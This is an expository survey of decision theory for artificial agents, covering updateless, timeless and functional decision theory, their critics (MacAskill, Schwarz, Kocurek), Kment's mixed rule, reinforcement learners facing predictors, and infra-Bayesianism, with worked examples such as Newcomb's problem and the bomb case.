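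A faster computer wouldn't be enough, because an environment could reward exactly one of these policies and punish all the others, and no agent could discover which. Diffractor argues that earlier versions of the theory obscured this difficulty by putting an enormous amount of information about the environment into the prior without explaining where it came from. The series therefore considers only environments with more structure, and looks for an algorithm that improves its acts step by step until it reaches a policy that is probably good, though perhaps not the best.

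Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) also starts from the conflict with learning. A predictor asks an agent for money because a coin landed tails, then returns every week to ask again because of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 every week that the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent should keep paying forever, because the calculation never changes. After 100 weeks it has paid a total of $10,000 to benefit itself in a world where the coin landed heads, though it has known from the start that the coin landed tails. Demski expects many readers to find this foolish, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

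A broad prior makes this problem much worse. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of living in a world where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is ordinary updating. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards. It will still refuse the mugger if the lizards' reward is large enough, because its policy on Earth affects what it would have received from them. Learning agents need broad priors, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

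Demski considers a rule called eventual learning, under which an agent ignores each fact for a while but uses it in the end. Such an agent would eventually stop paying the weekly mugger. An imagined opponent in the essay objects that any updating gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself to update less. Demski answers that nobody has proved an updateless agent would leave its own code alone either. If people can see that a broad prior leads to foolish payments, the agent may see it too and rewrite itself.

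A better argument in the essay starts from uncertainty about the prior itself. Suppose designers want an AI system to use humanity's prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic. The system will be able to work out which is right, so it would be absurd for it to ignore that discovery and give the two equal weight forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position as the designers, because they are still working out which prior to endorse. This argument supports some updating, but it doesn't determine which discoveries should change the prior and which should only tell the agent where it is.

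### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski proposes a compromise. In his example, people value either rainbows or puppies, and an AI system gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The system will soon find out which they value. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so an updateless system behaves as if it had updated on what it found out.

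The result changes if people also care about what the system would have done in the other possible world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making whichever one people value still averages 95. So an updateless system makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski's solution treats the hypotheses like parties in a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the system acts as an ordinary updating agent would. That gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. The system then looks for the policy with the highest value of

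(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Here U₁ and U₂ are the utilities that the policy gives the two hypotheses, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without an agreement. The policy must leave neither hypothesis worse off. Always making rainbows would cut the puppy hypothesis's utility from 90 to 0, so the system rejects it. In this example there is nothing to trade, and the system makes what people want.

The same rule seems to favour refusing in Nesov's mugging with a digit of pi. Without an agreement, the agent refuses and both hypotheses get nothing. Paying would give $10,000 to the hypothesis that the digit is odd and take $100 from the hypothesis that it is even, which gets nothing in return. Demski had already pointed out in 2024 that a branch that only loses has no motive to bargain. But if a second predictor makes the same offer with odd and even reversed, the case becomes a counterfactual prisoner's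 dilemma. Both hypotheses then gain by agreeing to pay, so the agent pays.

Demski admits a serious flaw. If two hypotheses about what people want are exact opposites, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so at least one term in the product is never above zero. The system then has no preference among policies that would do better under all the other hypotheses. A commenter also questioned the rainbow example, arguing that if people care about both worlds equally, rainbows are the better choice because they are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be true if the two probabilities expressed what people want. But they express uncertainty about what people want, and a system that makes rainbows for people who love puppies has made an avoidable mistake.

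LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, lists three posts, the newest of which is *Geometric UDT*. None of the three gives a rule for choosing f(n), and Macé and colleagues set mathematical facts aside. There is still no agreed way to tell whether an agent that knows the 10,000th digit of pi should decide as though it didn't.

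## Functional decision theory and its critics, 2010 to 2026

Dai's agents reason about programs, Slepnev's agents search for proofs, and Demski's agents consult market prices. Another line of work keeps the graphs of causal decision theory but changes which node the agent sets when comparing options. It began with timeless decision theory in 2010 and led to functional decision theory in 2017.

### Timeless decision theory

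In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) takes up Nozick's challenge to one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoker's, where an act is evidence of harm but doesn't cause it.

Yudkowsky's example of a harmless act is chewing gum. A gene makes people fond of gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, 8% of those who chew die, compared with 11% of those who don't. Chewing therefore lowers the risk of death in both groups, but learning that a friend chews gum is alarming because it suggests that the friend has the gene.

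Yudkowsky distinguishes the two problems by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the predictor examines it, the agent would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, which would leave the gene in place and raise the agent's risk of death by 3 to 10 percentage points. So the two problems differ even by the causal agent's own standards.

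Timeless decision theory represents this difference in a causal graph. One node stands for the output of the agent's computation, and arrows run from it to the agent's act and to the prediction, just as a node for an unknown product can link two calculators that compute it. The agent scores each option as if it were setting the node's value. In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one-box" changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent one-boxes. No arrow runs from the node to the gene, so the agent chews gum.

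A timeless agent still updates on what it sees. In counterfactual mugging, its graph may include an arrow from its computation to the $10,000 reward, but once it sees that the coin landed tails, it ignores the case in which it would get the reward, so it has no clear reason to pay.

Yudkowsky argues that a causal or evidential agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. The same test counts against the timeless agent, which would want to rewrite itself to pay the counterfactual mugger if it expected to meet one.

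### The functional rule

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the node for the computation and change how the agent uses observations. They call the link between agent and predictor subjunctive dependence. The behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both compute it. The predictor needn't run the agent's program, since an accurate mental model of the agent also computes the function. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

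For an agent that has observed x, the causal and functional rules are

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(act = a), x) × U(outcome)

Functional: EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(F(x) = a)) × U(outcome)

F is the agent's decision function, and F(x) is its output for the observation x. A causal agent sets its physical act and restricts its probabilities to cases in which x is true. A functional agent sets F(x) wherever it is computed. It uses x to identify which output to set, but not to rule out cases in which x is false.

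The agent's graph must contain a node for the function that reads the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless because an agent can have a variable for its own output without knowing the value, and programmers know how to write programs that contain descriptions of themselves.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, functional and evidential decision theory both give one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

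An agent that follows this reasoning will be nearly certain that it will one-box, and therefore that the box is full. It still will not switch to taking both boxes, because it evaluates two-boxing by supposing that F returns "two-box", in which case the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty.

For Parfit's hitchhiker, x is the observation "I am in town". With a driver who is right 99% of the time and a life worth $1,000,000, paying has an expected value of $989,010 and refusing $10,000, so the functional agent pays even though it can see that it is already safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people want the hitchhiker to pay but would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are open. Because the two problems have the same structure, they distrust intuitions that depend so much on the story.

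Proponents of functional decision theory also want to avoid the faults of the evidential rule, and their best example is a blackmail letter. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means that the house is sound.

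Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A homeowner who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. Both the causal and the functional rule favour refusing. The causal agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. The functional agent also considers that its policy affects whether the letter arrives, but refuses because the policy doesn't affect whether there are termites.

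*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In the case that gives the paper its name, Death will visit a man tomorrow in whichever city an appointment book predicts he will be in. He can stay in Damascus and enjoy his last evening, or travel all night to Aleppo. An agent that follows causal decision theory thinks it should flee if it expects to stay, and stay if it expects to flee. An agent that follows functional decision theory supposes that the book's prediction matches whatever it decides, so it stays and enjoys the evening.

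Updateless decision theory gives the same verdicts on these cases. Dai's agent uses a list of world programs and an unexplained "mathematical intuition", whereas the functional agent needs a graph showing what depends on its function. Like Dai's first version, the printed formula for functional decision theory chooses an output for one observation at a time, so it has trouble when two numbered copies need to choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to choose whole policies, but that the difference doesn't matter for their examples.

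### Supposing what mathematics rules out

Functional decision theory relies on counterpossibles, because an agent whose function returns "one-box" has to suppose that the same function returns "two-box", which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would update an agent's beliefs on the supposition that a given mathematical sentence is true. They couldn't define one, so their formula takes a finished graph as an input. Pearl and others have methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for graphs of mathematical dependence. The expected $990,000 for one-boxing therefore depends on an arrow that Yudkowsky and Soares drew themselves, from F (the output of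 the agent's decision function) to the prediction.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of his referee's report on the paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. He describes three difficulties with impossible suppositions.

- By the standard of proofs by contradiction, anything follows from a false mathematical supposition, as Barnett also objects. If F returned "two-box", the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Spurious proofs are the concrete form of this problem.
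- The agent must presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic while it makes the supposition. But elementary arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's revised credences break the laws of probability.
- Nobody has explained what happens to F's outputs in other problems when the agent changes one of them. If they change too, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else.

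Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor would respond to a different output. The comparison works best while the agent is unsure of its output, as a mathematician is unsure of an open conjecture, and is less helpful once the agent is nearly certain that it one-boxes.

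In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek answers the difficulty about probability by distinguishing the agent's use of logical words from the theorist's. On this account, to suppose something impossible is to reinterpret the words that express it. When an agent supposes "A and not A", its word "not" may take on a new meaning. The theorist who states the laws of probability still uses "not" in the ordinary sense, and the laws still hold in the theorist's language, so an agent can suppose impossible things without incoherent credences. But there are a great many ways to reinterpret "F returns two-box", and the agent still has to find one under which the box is empty and everything irrelevant stays the same.

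### "I am the kind of agent who chooses this"

Schwarz also asks why the agent must suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which involves no contradiction because agents of either kind could exist. If the agent were a two-boxer, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and left the box empty, so this supposition also favours one-boxing.

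Kocurek develops a similar idea by treating "my decision function" as a description, like "the winner of the election", which would have picked out someone else if the votes had gone differently. He argues that an agent needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it runs and stays certain whatever it supposes. Few people know themselves that well, but a program that can read its own source code might, and functional decision theory was developed with such agents in mind from the start.

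Yudkowsky and Soares don't say why they hold the function fixed, but cases with independent copies suggest a reason. Barnett's two students, for example, independently built agents that share a function. If one agent supposes that it is a different kind of agent, nothing follows about the other, so the first agent defects. If it supposes instead that the shared function returns "cooperate", the other agent cooperates too, and both do better.

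Schwarz illustrates a drawback of the wider supposition with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose that he values a childless life at 10, a life with children at 1 and never existing at 0, and that his father's choice matches the theory's output with probability 0.95.

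- F returns "have children": 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- F returns "don't": 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

An agent who follows functional decision theory has children and is miserable, although he already exists and could have had a life worth 10. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of man who stays childless, nothing about his father changes, so he stays childless.

A reader objected that the story needs an endless line of fathers who each faced the same choice, and that it becomes contradictory if each son is certain to choose as his father did. Schwarz answered that he had meant all his cases to allow for error, so none of them is impossible. The same feature of the theory produces both the man's trouble and the students' gain, so a defender can't easily remove one and keep the other.

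### Which processes compute the agent's function

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like the agent's algorithm. In one example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor only asks where people come from. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But the link between choice and prediction is merely statistical, so on the most natural reading of the theory, an agent who follows it takes both boxes.

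Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters of functional decision theory could accept two-boxing against predictors that only sort people into categories. Neal also recommends two-boxing in these cases, though on causal grounds. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. One-boxers could also object that functional agents end up with less money in these cases.

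MacAskill's next objection concerns the boundary between the two kinds of link. If a physical process, like the gene in the smoking example, makes people one-box and also puts money in their boxes, a functional agent should take both boxes. If someone instead inspects the process, works out who will one-box, and puts in the money by hand, that person is making predictions, so the agent should apparently take one box. A long series of cases could connect these two, with the inspector understanding slightly more in each. Somewhere in the series a tiny change must reverse the recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

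A defender can answer part of this by treating dependence as a matter of degree, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they discuss imperfect models. Let t be the amount by which setting F to "one-box" raises the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then better by

$1,000,000 × t − $1,000.

This margin changes smoothly as t rises, and the recommendation switches at t = 0.001. Every theory that maximises expected utility has such switching points, and near them the agent loses little by choosing wrongly. But this defence requires a way to measure t for an inspector who half understands what they are doing, and the theory doesn't include one.

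MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator wouldn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign calculator's users take the sign to mark positive numbers.

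This example may be less damaging than it looks, because under either interpretation anyone who reads one display can work out the other. The outputs are therefore linked even if the functions differ. MacAskill's related worry, that the theory finds too many links, is harder to answer. Under most accounts of physical computation, a process can count as running many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function under some mapping, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice of boxes. The theory needs a rule that excludes such mappings but preserves the agent's link to the predictor.

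### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection, which doesn't depend on any of these obscurities, is a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left-hand box only if the simulation chose the right-hand one. She erred once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

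Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. The functional rule compares these expected losses:

- Left: D ÷ 10²⁴
- Right: $100

Taking the left-hand box is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the expected loss from taking it is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, so the functional agent takes the left-hand box even though it can see the bomb inside. The causal and evidential agents compare D with $100 and take the right-hand box.

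MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the result of each act should take the act with the best result. He considers functional decision theory's recommendation to burn worse than anything causal or evidential decision theory recommends.

Demski answers that the agent should judge the choice by the probabilities it had before it saw the note. Out of 10²⁴ agents disposed to go left, one on average burns to death and the rest each save $100. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that the error rate in MacAskill's story already implies the cases in which agents save $100.

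MacAskill offers a counterexample to judging choices by the prior. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones has tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by their prior, but they should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever turns out to taste better. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't settle the bomb case, where the best policy by the prior kills the agent looking at the bomb. MacAskill denies that savings in other cases give this agent any reason to die.

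The objection works only if the simulated agent saw the same bomb and the same note. If it saw two boxes and no bomb, an agent that sees a bomb knows that its situation differs from the simulation's. Its response to the bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so under functional decision theory it should pay the $100.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 reply to critics, builds on this version. The simulated agent sees everything the real one sees, so the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, going left leads the predictor to leave the bomb out. On this argument, MacAskill was wrong to describe the agent as choosing in full knowledge that it will burn.

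This repeats the simulation argument and has the same limits. A commenter suggested a predictor that studies the agent's brain without simulating it. The agent then has no reason to think it is a copy, yet the functional formula still favours the left-hand box. A selfish agent should also take the right-hand box. The argument may justify taking the left-hand box in MacAskill's own story, but not the general rule.

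Other commenters thought the note made the problem incoherent. As with the actual-situation rule for open boxes, a predictor that always leaves a truthful note can't be reliable about an agent that does the opposite of what the note predicts. But this objection doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left, for which the scenario is consistent, though very unlikely.

A further defence splits the problem into two cases. If the predictor reasoned correctly, an agent that goes left can't be facing a bomb, so supposing that it burns is a contradiction. If she made a mistake, the agent should go right. All the rival theories allow an agent to weigh such cases by their probabilities, and the first case has a probability of almost 1.

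The critic's best answer is that the agent can see the bomb, so if it goes left, the predictor has certainly made a mistake. The functional agent does not let its choice change the probability of a mistake, because nothing it decides can make the predictor more or less careful. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether the chance of a mistake should stay at one in 10²⁴ for an agent that sees the bomb and is about to go left. Keeping the chance fixed gets the hitchhiker out of the desert, even though he too seems to see that refusing to pay would be safe. In the bomb case, the same rule leads the agent to choose death to save money it will never use.

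### Which theory gets the most utility

Yudkowsky and Soares regard utility as the final test. They argue that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, because she will get more of what she wants. They also point out that evidential agents would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in open boxes, whereas a functional agent never expects information to harm it.

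MacAskill answers that the best theory for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, she would do better with any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, but he objects that they can't say which cases are fair. He suspects that they are answering a different question from their rivals. Causal and evidential decision theory are standards for judging acts, while the daughter argument is about which procedure an agent should run. The best procedure for a human being is probably a collection of rough habits unlike any of these theories.

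He prefers to apply the causal rule separately to acts, characters and anything else one might choose. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even if it is better to be a person who cooperates. This is close to Parfit's view of useful dispositions, and it means the agent knows that the right character will lead it to act wrongly.

Schwarz also objects to how the success of functional decision theory is measured. Among agents facing a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Functional agents do better only if one also counts the agents whom blackmailers left alone. He thinks a designer could get the same protection by changing what agents want. In his version of the twins' game, both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves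 ten. A causal agent who cares equally about both sentences compares the total years served. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way, so she stays silent. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where there is nobody else to care about, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise.

Demski describes functional decision theory as an umbrella term for a family of theories and updateless decision theory as its clearest member. On his account, an updateless agent gets the "most utility" in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value by its own prior. That claim is precise, and it is true for one agent with known probabilities, but it can persuade only people who already accept the prior as the right standard.

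Sjölander proposes a test that doesn't mention priors and compares theories by what would happen if some intervention, such as education, made a whole population follow one of them. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this test tells agents to choose the act that they believe would give them personally the most utility. In Newcomb's problem, the result will presumably depend on whether the education comes before or after the prediction, so the old dispute would arise again.

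The argument continued into the summer of 2026. A critical post from June, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, insists that decision theories are about which choices are sensible, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One commenter called this an attempt to win by definition. A July post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests presenting the same recommendations as cooperation with one's past self. On that view, a person could pay the driver for reasons like those for keeping a promise, without first accepting a new account of what depends on the choice.

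### When fixed facts determine the act

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also departs from the causal rule, but without supposing anything impossible. The paper starts from a bet that Ahmed devised. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down, and it bets on which of these the past has determined.

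| | Past determined "keep it down" | Past determined "raise it" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't affect the past, so the causal rule gives the left-hand column the same probability p whichever act the agent chooses. The expected payoff is 11p − 1 dollars for raising the arm and 11p − 10 for keeping it down, so a causal agent raises its arm. But if it raises its arm, the past must have determined that it would, and it loses $1, whereas if it keeps its arm down, it wins $1. The $10 in the table is unattainable, because to collect it the agent would have to do what the past had ruled out.

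Kment concludes that an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those facts. From this the paper derives a mixture of the two older rules:

U(a) = w × (evidential value of a) + (1 − w) × (causal value of a)

Here w is the agent's credence that the fixed facts determine whether it does a, given that they don't rule a out. The agent calculates the evidential value assuming that the fixed facts determine its act, and the causal value assuming that they don't.

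In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain its choice is determined should therefore take one box, and an agent that is certain it isn't should take both. For agents in between, the answer depends on the details. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and w is the same for both acts. One-boxing is better by $979,000 on the evidential side and worse by $1,000 on the causal side, so it wins if

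979,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

or w is above about 0.001. With such a predictor, anyone who takes determinism at all seriously should one-box.

Kment's rule doesn't mention the agent's function, so it needs no account of which processes compute that function. For the same reason, it treats a gene and a predictor alike. If an agent is sure its choice is determined and smoking is still evidence of the gene, the rule recommends not smoking, a result functional decision theory was meant to avoid. The rule also has the agent update on what it sees, so both parts of the formula recommend paying $100 to avoid the bomb and refusing to pay the driver once the hitchhiker is in town.

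## How learning agents behave when they are predicted, 2015 to 2026

The agents discussed so far choose by a rule that somebody wrote. Many AI systems instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Its designers don't have to decide in advance whether it should treat a prediction as varying with its choice, but the way it learns from rewards can commit it to one answer.

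### The classical rules over a series of acts

Philosophers usually state causal and evidential decision theory for a single choice, but a learning agent acts many times. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The agent's environment has a hidden state, such as a parasite or the contents of a closed box, which may be linked to both what the agent sees and what it does. The agent assigns a nonzero probability to every action it might take later.

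There turn out to be two natural ways to extend the evidential rule and only one way to extend the causal rule. They differ in how the agent predicts its next observation:

- Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act)
- Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act, all later acts follow the policy)
- Causal: P(next observation | history, do(next act))

The two evidential versions disagree in a case with the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent may meet a kitten later, and it can first pay to see a doctor, who will find and remove any parasite. The policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten. Even before any kitten appears, it counts this as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets this evidence only when it meets a kitten, so it pays for the doctor.

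Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal rule gives the same predictions whether one intervenes on the whole future policy or only on the next act. An intervention cuts the link between an act and the hidden state, so planned acts provide no evidence about that state. Barnett's policy-based theory avoids this result because it intervenes on an earlier node, which influences both the act and the prediction.

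In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both of Newcomb's boxes. The causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. It then takes only the closed box and ends up with about $700,000. The evidential agents don't buy the contract because they expect to take only the closed box anyway. But they refuse a chance to look into the closed box before choosing, so planning over many steps doesn't remove the fault that appeared with open boxes.

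### Learners that estimate the value of each act

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what ordinary learning algorithms do when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. Their motivating example is self-driving cars. If engineers pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, other drivers can't tell which is in use, and careful driving may look better. But once everyone knows the cars are always careful, people start cutting them off.

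The learners in the paper keep an estimate of the reward for each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not how its random choice will come out. Let p be the probability that the learner one-boxes. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5 in the same two cases. The average rewards are

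- One-box: 10p
- Two-box: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, for a reward of 10, but two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 gets an average reward of 9 from one-boxing and 14 from two-boxing, so it shifts towards two-boxing. This makes the predictor less likely to fill the box, and both rewards fall. The learner ends up always two-boxing, for a reward of 5. It acts as causal decision theory recommends, though nobody programmed it to, because it holds the prediction fixed whenever it compares its two reward estimates.

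Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if every act it uses is among the best available, given that the environment is responding to that same policy. Bell and colleagues prove the general result that any policy a learner settles on is ratifiable, provided that its estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops experimenting early can still get stuck on one-boxing, because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.

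Ratifiable policies can also be poor when nobody is working against the learner. Suppose the learner plays against an opponent that copies its policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because switching to A while the opponent still chooses B earns nothing. The absent-minded driver keeps taking the first exit for the same reason.

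If the rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may never reach it. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the learner stays in Damascus with probability p, Death goes there with probability p. Staying is then worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing 10p, so only p = 1/2 is ratifiable, with an average reward of 5. A common type of learner takes the act with the higher estimated reward except for rare experiments, so it can't choose each city half the time. Whichever act it mostly takes, the other starts to look better.

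Another type of learner gives each act a probability that rises with the act's estimated value, and gradually becomes less random. It can settle on a mixture of acts. The paper tests it on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and in simulations the learner reliably found this policy if its randomness fell slowly enough. But the paper also constructs a problem with three acts in which even this learner almost surely never settles. The same seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors if a loss is worth -10, a win is worth 1 and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. The simulated learners kept switching between acts, though there is no proof that they would do so forever.

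### When learners take one box

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had reported an apparently opposite result. In their experiments, unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which is usually one-boxing. The two results are compatible if the predictors differ. If a predictor is right 99% of the time about each individual act, a learner that tries both acts will average $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it will learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues' predictor uses only the learner's probabilities of choosing each act, so trying an act doesn't change the prediction.

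A learner can also estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. It then estimates 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing, so it one-boxes. Earlier work on learners of this kind generally found that they choose what the evidential rule recommends. The drawback, as with updateless decision theory, is that there are many policies to evaluate.

The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act. The agent's choice can then depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer can't see into the boxes and uses the causal rule, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes even if its own theory is evidential. If the overseer looks inside before scoring, the agent's theory matters again, because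 an evidential agent expects one-boxing to go with a full box and a high score.

Some environments penalise agents for learning from their rewards. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the environment simulates the agent after each act to check whether it would have done the same if all its past rewards had been 0. The agent gets 1 if so and −1 if not. An agent that ignores rewards from the start gets 1 every time. An agent that works out the pattern from its rewards may get −1, because its simulated copy has seen only zeros and may not have worked out the pattern.

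### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor, who later wrote *UDT1.01*, proposed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian learner needs a hypothesis that describes its environment exactly, which is unrealistic if the environment contains a predictor as complex as the learner. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead believe only that the true probability distribution belongs to some set, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set.

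For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. In the worst case, the bet's expected value is 0.4 × $11 − 0.6 × $10 = −$1.60, so the agent declines.

This rule alone would make the agent two-box. The set contains one environment for each prediction, one-boxing or two-boxing, so the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Kosoy and Diffractor therefore add the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward in any environment whose prediction it contradicts.

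| Act | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent never collects the infinite reward. The reward only keeps the contradicted environment from being the worst case, so the agent evaluates each act only with the prediction that matches it, and then one-boxes. The trick resembles the rule that makes a proof-searching agent do whatever it proves it won't do, since both deal with predictions that the agent could falsify.

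The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging. Acting against the prediction on tails earns the infinite reward, so the worst case for each policy is that the predictor expected it. In that case, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0.

The agent still pays after seeing tails, because its update method keeps a record of the utility it would have received in the cases it has ruled out. In the environment where the predictor expected payment, that record contributes 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and paying subtracts 0.5 × $100 = $50. The total is again $4,950, so the agent's choice doesn't change when the coin lands.

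When the boxes are open and the predictor is perfect, an agent that would one-box on seeing the million still has a worst case of $1,000, the same as an agent that always two-boxes. Under the full-box rule, the agent should find the million there. But its set of environments also includes one in which the predictor expected it to two-box and left the box empty. In that environment the agent never sees the million, so it never contradicts the prediction, and it can do no better than take the $1,000.

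The problem disappears if the predictor wrongly fills the box or leaves it empty 1% of the time. In the environment that caused the problem, the agent now has a 1% chance of seeing the million and contradicting the prediction by taking one box. One percent of an infinite reward is still infinite, so this environment is no longer the worst case. The policies then have the values in the earlier table for a 1% error rate, and the agent one-boxes when it sees the million.

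An infra-Bayesian agent therefore acts much like an updateless one, except that it ignores what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* argues that the causal and evidential rules both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, which is a further reason to look beyond these classical theories. The infra-Bayesian agent's drawback is pessimism, since it gives up good bets whenever its set of environments includes one in which they go badly.

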